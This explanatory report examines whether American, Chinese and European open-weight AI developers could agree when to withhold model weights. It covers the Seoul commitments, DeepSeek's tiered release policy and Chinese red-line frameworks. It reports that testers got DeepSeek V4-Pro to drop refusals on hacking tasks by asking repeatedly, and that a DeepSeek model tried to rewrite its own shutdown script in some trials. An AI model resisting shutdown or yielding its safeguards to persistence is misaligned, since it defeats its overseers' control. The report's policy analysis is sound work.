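# Could American, Chinese and European open-weight AI developers agree on when to withhold model weights?

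## What is a shared release threshold, and who would have to agree to one?

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only through a website or a programming interface (API). Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that this shorthand is imprecise, because developers seldom publish the training data or code. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open source requires.

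Companies in the United States, China and Europe all publish capable models in this way. Users can run them privately, adapt them to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. For the same reason, a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back, and some developers have begun to state conditions under which they would keep weights private. A shared release threshold would be a set of such conditions that developers agree on.

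### Why a release is permanent

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers. The developer can screen requests with a classifier (a second model trained to spot dangerous ones), monitor accounts, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone bypasses it and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These service-level safeguards depend on control over access. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it. There is also no "kill switch" to turn it off, as Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Users also share copies with each other, so deleting the original download page does little to stop the model spreading.

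Training a model to decline harmful requests is one kind of safeguard that remains when the weights are released, because it changes the weights themselves. But a user who has the weights can often remove it with further training, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without retraining by asking again a few times.

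A test by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, gives a rough idea of how much a provider's filters can matter. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the filters active and in 40% without them. The higher figure is the relevant one for a downloaded copy, which lacks those filters, and a safety test run only on the hosted service would miss it.

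### Absolute thresholds, relative thresholds and marginal risk

A release threshold is a level of dangerous capability or risk at which a developer will withhold a model's weights or publish them only under stated conditions. The threshold is shared when several developers apply it in the same way.

An absolute threshold depends only on what the model can do. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A developer might promise never to publish a model that completes all 32 steps unaided. A relative threshold depends on how the model compares with those already available. For example, a developer might promise to withhold any model that is better at hacking than any that people can already download. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 relies heavily on such comparisons.

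The case for a relative threshold rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk from models and tools already available. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were published but not yet distributed to create working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. If a second developer now published an equally skilled model, attackers would gain little, so the marginal risk would be close to zero, although the release could still breach an absolute threshold.

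A shared absolute threshold stays where the parties set it, but a relative one rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. A single developer outside the agreement can therefore raise the limit for everyone in it. A relative threshold can also rise in small steps, each adding little risk to the last, until it permits a capability that none of the parties would have released all at once. Both kinds of threshold depend on tests, which developers do not yet run in the same way.

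### The developers whose consent would matter

Twelve companies account for most of the open-weight models that come near the frontier or come from a firm able to reach it.

| Developer | Home | Open-weight model or family, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM 5.3 |
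| Tencent | China | Hunyuan family |
| MiniMax | China | M series |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Google | United States | Gemma family |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 |

The American part of the list is changing quickly. On 15 October 2026 Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters under the heading *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*. Less than seven weeks later Amazon (2026) released Ergo and reported that it scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 56.6 for Meta's model. Others could join the twelve. Mozilla, for example, describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

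Several of these companies publish the weights of one model but keep a stronger one closed. According to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's representative Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for holding back Muse Wonder. OpenAI and Google sell their flagships, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only as closed models. Alibaba and Mistral have published some leading models and kept others closed, including Qwen3-Max and Mistral Medium 3 in 2025. Moonshot, by contrast, put its flagship on its own API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later, a release TechNode covered in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

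So the same threshold would require more of some developers than others. Google could accept it and keep selling Gemini as before, but Moonshot would have to stop distributing its main product in the way that has made it popular. Chinese open-weight models are widely used. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

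### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general capability index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

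These figures depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly outscores the closed Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, 77.9 to 75.2, but scores only about half as high on a test of scientific work, 35.7 to 70.2. An overall average can therefore hide a wide gap in the specific skill a threshold covers.

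There are better figures for hacking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks, and it thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models. The American government's testing body, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026.

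Later tests suggest that the gap has stopped shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry found that GLM 5.3 scored at the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder reported that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

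The gap between closed and open-weight models sets the time available for an agreement, because outsiders generally learn that a dangerous capability is possible when a closed model first displays it. The parties would then have to describe the capability, choose a test, set a level and get everyone's consent before the first open-weight model reaches that level. After that, an absolute threshold at that level would do little to prevent the capability from spreading. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If open-weight models follow four to seven months later, they would match those two between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and the Kimi K3 result suggests that they may take longer. Still,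 a few months is very little time for twelve companies on three continents to negotiate a threshold.

Developers could gain time in two ways. They could agree on levels that no model has yet reached, which means describing a capability before anyone has seen it. Or the closed laboratories could warn the others earlier, since they probably reach these scores with private models before they release anything. Raschka makes that last point as a caveat to the 93 days.

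### Why nearly everyone would have to agree

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere. The same doubt applies to any agreement that only some developers join, because an attacker needs just one sufficiently capable model, from any developer.

A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that *n* developers sign, and that each keeps the agreement over some period with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them keep it with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For twelve developers at 95% each:

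0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

An agreement among twelve quite reliable developers would hold only slightly more often than it would fail. If each developer were only 90% reliable, the agreement would hold 28% of the time. For it to hold 90% of the time, each would have to be about 99.1% reliable.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that developers act independently. They watch each other, and one release could give the rest a reason to follow. Many firms can also face the same pressure to comply, for example when one government regulates six of them. If the twelve always kept or broke the agreement together, it would hold with probability 95%, the same as for one firm. Rivalry can have the opposite effect. The more firms hold back, the more customers a firm can win by publishing, so each may become less likely to comply as more of the others do.

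The twelve developers are not equally close to any given threshold. On DeepSWE, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7 in Amazon's tests, more than seventy points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a promise about models with Kimi's level of programming skill would not restrict Nvidia for now. If only three developers were near the threshold, the same 95% for each would give 86% for all three. That makes an early agreement among the leaders more promising than one among all twelve, though followers catch up and would have to be bound by the time they do.

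The calculation is too pessimistic in counting any breach as total failure, since even a six-month delay in a release gives defenders six more months to repair their software. It is also too optimistic, because it leaves out developers who never signed and thieves who might steal withheld weights.

### Agreement, imitation and law

Developers or their governments could set a shared threshold by explicitly agreeing to one text. Each developer could then commit to withholding weights only if the others do too, which addresses the fear of being the only one to hold back. Hedlin argues that such a bargain would be easier if both the United States and China had frontier open-weight models, because both sides would be giving up something comparable. An American proposal that restrained only Chinese models could look like a pretext for weakening a competitor. Ergo and Muse Spark Open reduce that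 suspicion somewhat, but the leading American open-weight model is still about three months behind the leading Chinese one by Raschka's measure.

Developers can come to share a rule without negotiating if one adopts it and others copy it, either because customers or regulators come to expect it or because copying saves them the work of writing their own. DeepSeek's policy already refers to red-line categories (levels of risk that nobody should cross) from a framework published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. Moonshot took a different step on its own. It said that it had cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Rivals could copy that too, and a developer that makes its model worse at hacking may stay below a threshold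 without having to withhold the weights. But a firm that copies a rule has promised nothing to the firm it copied from, and can drop the rule when a competitor does.

A government could set a threshold by law, either forbidding developers to publish weights above it or attaching conditions. The law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that would not have volunteered. It would not bind developers abroad, and downloaded files cross borders easily, so a shared legal threshold would need similar rules in the United States, China and the European Union. The US government had taken few steps toward such a law by autumn 2026. Mozilla notes that it debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

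## What did Chinese firms promise at Seoul in 2024, and what came of it?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. American, European and Chinese developers of open-weight models all signed the same text, so how well they have kept to it is some of the best evidence of how they might treat a shared release threshold.

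### What the signatories agreed to do

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. It would explain how it chose those thresholds and monitor how close its models came to them. It would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish a safety framework setting all of this out by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

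Each company makes almost all the substantive decisions itself. The commitments name no dangerous capabilities, tests or threshold levels. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, and it judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Thresholds should also reflect input from the company's home government where appropriate, and should align with international agreements which that government has joined. An American and a Chinese company could both follow this advice and still set different thresholds.

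The text does not mention open-weight models. It refers to weights twice, both times as "unreleased" weights that a company should keep secure. It does not define deployment, but publishing weights is presumably a way of deploying a model, in which case the promise not to deploy covers it. However, a company may count its safeguards when it estimates the remaining risk, and no clause requires it to exclude filters that run on its own servers and are not released with the weights.

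Another difficulty is that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. An open-weight developer whose best model always trails by three or four months could argue that it has never built a model they cover. It could argue this even if its model were far better at hacking than any that existed when it signed.

### Which open-weight developers signed

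The UK government highlighted the Chinese signature, saying near the top of its press release that leading companies, "including from China and the UAE", had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the poor turnout did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

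Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that they were MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that specialises in open models. Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic joined at the same time, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists these additions as its latest update.

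Eight of the twelve open-weight developers listed earlier are therefore signatories: Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax. The other four, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent, are all Chinese, and Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model. Alibaba and Tencent are investors in both MiniMax and Z.ai, according to MLex, but a company's signature does not bind its investors.

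### Who published a framework

Z.ai had almost nine months to write its framework before the Paris summit, while MiniMax and 01.AI had three days. None of them met the deadline. In December 2025, ten months later, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, still listed all three among the companies without a framework. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers that Singer co-wrote, had also concluded that no Chinese signatory had done what it promised at Seoul.

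More is known about Z.ai than about the other two. Its leaders had begun to speak more openly about existential risk by the end of 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that they had not turned this talk into quantitative safety plans. It found the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing a safety framework for it and did not answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

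Z.ai was more cautious with its next release, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. This resembles what the Seoul commitments require of a company that finds a serious risk. But Z.ai had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell what test result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private.

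American signatories were much more likely to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection had not, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Mistral, the one European signatory, had no framework either. Of the other five non-Chinese signatories, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi had published one. Samsung had a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had none. In all, twelve of the twenty signatories had done what they promised, at least in form.

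Companies outside China missed the deadline too. Five of the six companies without a framework are known mainly for open-weight models: Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. Such developers may have more to lose from a framework, because they have to say when they would stop distributing their main product in the usual way. Size could explain the pattern equally well, since all five are far smaller than Google or Microsoft. Neither explanation fits every case. Nvidia and Meta wrote frameworks although they publish weights, and Magic wrote one although it is tiny.

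It is hard to say how many of the twelve frameworks exist because of the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. But when METR updated its comparison in March 2025, just after the Paris summit, it had nine more policies to examine. The deadline probably prompted several of these. Its effect then wore off, and no other signatory had published a framework by December.

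METR checks each policy for components including capability thresholds, security to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment. A policy can have all of these and still not say when the company would decline to publish the weights.

The quality of the documents is also low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the twelve, estimates that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept them.

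By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides. It linked the improvement to approaching compliance deadlines in American and EU law. If that is right, the law did more to improve the frameworks in 2026 than the companies' voluntary pledge had since the Paris summit.

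### The Chinese industry's own commitments

In December 2024, between the two summits, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the commitments, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the ministry, announced the signing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed, as did all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, but Moonshot did not. AGORA's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

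| Chinese developer | Seoul commitments | Framework by December 2025 | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed May 2024 | None | Signed |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | None | Signed |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | None | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not promised | Signed |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not promised | Signed |
| Tencent | Not signed | Not promised | Signed |
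| Moonshot | Not signed | Not promised | Not signed |

The companies promised to set up safety teams, protect their data and infrastructure, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. They also agreed to have specialists attack each model in tests, known as red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. For large models, the tests should focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The commitments do not include testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the dangers that release thresholds usually address.

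The text goes a little further than the Seoul commitments on open source. Signatories agree to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", without specifying what those measures are or whether they could include keeping the weights private. They also agree to define "realistic" baselines for risk, which sound much like thresholds, but they do not promise to stop if a model crosses one.

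Singer thought the Chinese commitments were directly inspired by the Seoul ones because the wording was so similar, and in places identical. But the Chinese text left out the red lines. He thinks this was because the Chinese government wanted AI to lift the economy and was wary of looking too restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. In his view, China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, in November 2023.

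Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days after his article appeared. The larger companies he had in mind, including DeepSeek, did not sign.

CAICT did follow up on the domestic commitments. In March 2025 it began collecting accounts of how companies were carrying them out, and in July it presented a revised text and a website at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the website listed five new signatories, all makers of phones, telecoms equipment or security software, and summarized 43 practices. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any particular company was doing.

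The revised text adds promises to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings and to share risk-assessment methods internationally. It still contains no threshold for stopping a release. CAICT said in an announcement carried by Secrss, a Chinese security news site, that it would next work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify what they had done.

The sources disagree about whether DeepSeek took part in this revision. The AI Frontiers article calls it conspicuously absent from the second round, but Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen, which include DeepSeek. The version of the text on Secrss lists no companies. DeepSeek's reported absence in July is therefore weak evidence that it had backed away from what it signed in December.

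### What the record suggests about a new pledge

Of the six leading Chinese open-weight developers, two signed the Seoul commitments and five signed the domestic ones. Most of them are evidently willing to make public safety promises, and even to borrow the wording of an international text. The domestic version had a ministry's backing and did not oblige signatories to halt, and either difference could have won over DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. A shared release threshold would need a promise to halt, but nobody has yet offered these firms a text with both that promise and the ministry's backing, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered more.

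The Seoul record better supports the view that such pledges bind no one. The text includes no penalty, no body to check compliance and no way to remove a company that does nothing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments when they appeared but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

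Only 60% of the Seoul signatories published a framework, far below the 95% reliability assumed in the earlier calculation. If each of the twelve open-weight developers had a 60% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply is about 0.2%. Withholding a flagship model is also a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a document.

Still, whether a Chinese company signed at Seoul has so far been a poor predictor of how it treats its weights. A company may publish a framework without holding back a dangerous model, or hold one back without publishing a framework. Z.ai never wrote the framework it had promised, but it did delay GLM-5.3. DeepSeek had promised no framework at Seoul, yet on 3 December 2026 it published conditions for withholding weights. That document is closer to what the Seoul commitments call for than anything the Chinese signatories are known to have produced, though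 it was missing from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

The domestic commitments may matter more, although they are less demanding. Singer points out that the AI Industry Alliance's recommendations and joint pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If CAICT's text led to binding rules in the same way, its clause on open source could become a legal duty for every Chinese developer, including Moonshot, which has signed neither pledge. CAICT would first have to specify which safety measures the clause requires and at what level of capability a developer must keep its weights private.

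## When do Chinese developers say they will withhold weights?

DeepSeek appears to be the only one of the six leading Chinese open-weight developers that has published a rule for keeping weights private. Moonshot has tried to make a model worse at hacking before publishing it, Tencent and Alibaba have announced similar measures, and Z.ai has delayed a release to run more tests. All of this is recent. Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers and found no public safety framework from the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

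### What DeepSeek's policy covers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, its term for the large-scale harm that very capable general-purpose models might cause. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), DeepSeek wanted a framework for identifying, measuring and reducing these risks throughout a model's life. The policy focuses on dual-use capabilities, which can be used for harmful as well as useful purposes.

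DeepSeek opened the document by confirming it would keep publishing weights. It argued that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and allow users to keep their data on their own machines. DeepSeek has much less control over published weights than over its hosted service, so it requires separate approval for each. It could refuse to publish a model's weights and still sell access through its API.

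The policy covers four areas of risk, as described by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The first is a model's ability to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The second is whether a model makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, obtain or use. The third is harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying a few decision-makers whose choices affect many others. The fourth is loss of control, in which an AI system drifts from its intended goals and eventually escapes human control. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, this last area includes models that copy or improve themselves.

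In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates the difference between the first two questions with a model that can deceive people but has no inclination to. That lack of inclination is less reassuring in a model that people can download, because a user can often retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly. Teaching a weak model a difficult new skill is usually much harder, so capability should count for more when DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights.

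### How DeepSeek sorts models into tiers

DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with two sets of reference models. The first set contains open-weight models, the strongest of which marks the lower boundary. The second contains frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels such as an API, and these mark the upper boundary.

| Tier | Level in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
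|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

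Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the frontier level is 80. A new DeepSeek model that scored 55 would be L1, one that scored 70 would be L2, and one that scored 80 would be L3. This example is simplified, since DeepSeek has not said it will reduce a risk area to one score.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets a separate tier for each area instead of an overall ranking. A model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks, and the L3 rating alone would keep its weights private unless DeepSeek could show a safety margin. This is sensible because an average over many skills could hide the one that makes a model dangerous.

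The L3 rule may seldom apply in the near future. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking, so a DeepSeek model a month or two ahead of every other open-weight model would still be below the closed frontier, and so in L2. Until DeepSeek catches up with the leading closed developers in one of the four areas, most of its difficult decisions will be about L2 models, for which it has not said that it must find a safety margin.

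The red lines are meant to be absolute, but the tiers are relative. DeepSeek only has to check a model against the red lines if its tier, which depends on how it compares with models already published, requires it. If another developer had already published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 and would not need the analysis that might reveal that it crossed the line too. DeepSeek could reply that releasing such a model adds little risk. The tiers also loosen as competitors publish stronger models.

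### How it tests models and who approves them

DeepSeek says it will test models without service-level safeguards before publishing their weights, because downloaded copies lack those safeguards. Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) lists this test among the conditions for L2. 观察者网 and TechNode report that the test applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish.

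Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is necessary but may not go far enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, argues that developers should measure what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights by training the model further. It says developers need to deliberately retrain a model for harmful tasks and then test it. The press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention switching off the safeguards but not retraining the model. If DeepSeek skips retraining, it could underestimate what a determined user could do.

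After the tests, the evaluators estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. 智东西 reports that they must also record how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the release would add, and how much it would contribute to risk that builds up over time. The last requirement could partly offset the weakness of the relative tiers, because it gives the evaluators a reason to consider successive releases together.

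For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will favour mitigations that still work after release, such as careful filtering of the training data. Other mitigations are much weaker. For example, the licence forbids harmful uses, but that will hardly deter someone already planning a crime. DeepSeek also says it will follow public reports and research about its published models.

DeepSeek's AI ethics committee has to approve the weights of any L2 or L3 model. Its members, at least seven including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and it reviews major changes to the policy. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases.

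If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), it may then pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. A red-line finding therefore need not keep the weights private permanently, because DeepSeek could publish a weaker version.

### Where the red lines come from

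DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published in July 2026. A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line and that its developer should tighten security and oversight. The framework has five red lines for DeepSeek's four risk areas because it treats chemical and biological dangers separately.

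The framework's first version, from July 2025, included a red line for biology, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The tests for this were two published sets of biology questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Crossing the line could lead to restrictions on developing the model further or releasing it.

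Taken literally, the wording is too broad to decide anything, since a good textbook also lowers barriers to some extent. Somebody has to judge how much help is too much. The framework organises this judgement around three factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people use the model, including who can supervise it.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause the harm, from a careless user to a well-funded group or the model itself.
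- **Enabling capability:** the skills that make the harm possible, especially any skill without which the attempt would fail.

When DeepSeek borrowed from the framework, the Shanghai laboratory had already applied version 1.0 to a range of models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examined seven areas of risk, including AI systems that copy themselves or collude with one another.

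Some of the framework's original measures, such as checking customers' identities and filtering API inputs and outputs, depend on the developer controlling access. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues instead propose three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. They also argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

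Part of their reasoning is that although most people cannot retrain a very large model, a professional team can strip out its safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to download. It would therefore be a mistake to set a threshold based only on what an average user could do.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor to the original three: society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. Better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA could make a given model safe enough to publish. That is reasonable for a product sold in one country, but downloaded weights also reach countries with weak defences, and Tse and colleagues do not explain which countries' defences should count.

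Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than offering the same model through an API. DeepSeek's policy includes it for both published weights and API access. Tse and colleagues also recommend a third-party audit for a model that exceeds the closed frontier. DeepSeek applies its strictest rule slightly earlier, as soon as a model reaches the frontier, but does not require anyone outside the company to approve the result.

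### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek's judgement

DeepSeek has set no numerical limits for its red lines. It relies on expert judgement and has not said how large a safety margin has to be. Two committees could therefore both follow the policy and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

The company has not promised to publish the safety margin either. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that an L3 release requires written internal records. Outsiders would have only the model card that DeepSeek publishes with each model. The card is meant to confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release. That is more than many developers offer, but the card could state that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin without giving its size. DeepSeek also promises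 model cards only for models it releases, so there might be no public record of a model that it held back entirely.

No one outside DeepSeek can veto a release either, although the committee may invite outside experts when necessary and Concordia AI tested V4-Pro at the company's request in November. Separating the testing and release teams helps, but the committee that makes the final decision includes members of management, who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. 刘 doubts that firms will enforce their own safety rules when these conflict with their business interests.

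These gaps matter more for a shared release threshold than for a company's private policy. If Moonshot or Meta withheld a model's weights because DeepSeek had promised to do the same, it would want to know what results would lead DeepSeek to withhold its own. DeepSeek's policy lists the questions it will ask and who will answer them, but doesn't specify which answers would be bad enough to prevent a release.

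It is also unclear whether the policy still represents DeepSeek's public position. 观察者网 compared DeepSeek's transparency page on 3 and 4 December and found that the document had been removed. Its article relied on copies that social-media users had saved. By 5 December, no outlet appears to have reported that the document was back or why DeepSeek had removed it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, published after the removal, still describes the policy as in place.

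DeepSeek may have removed the document because it published it too early, found a mistake in it, was reacting to users who feared the end of its open releases, or changed its mind. No evidence so far favours one explanation over the others. The document only summarised an internal policy, so the rules may still be in force, but other developers currently have no official text they can use to hold DeepSeek to them.

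### Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba: weaker hacking skills

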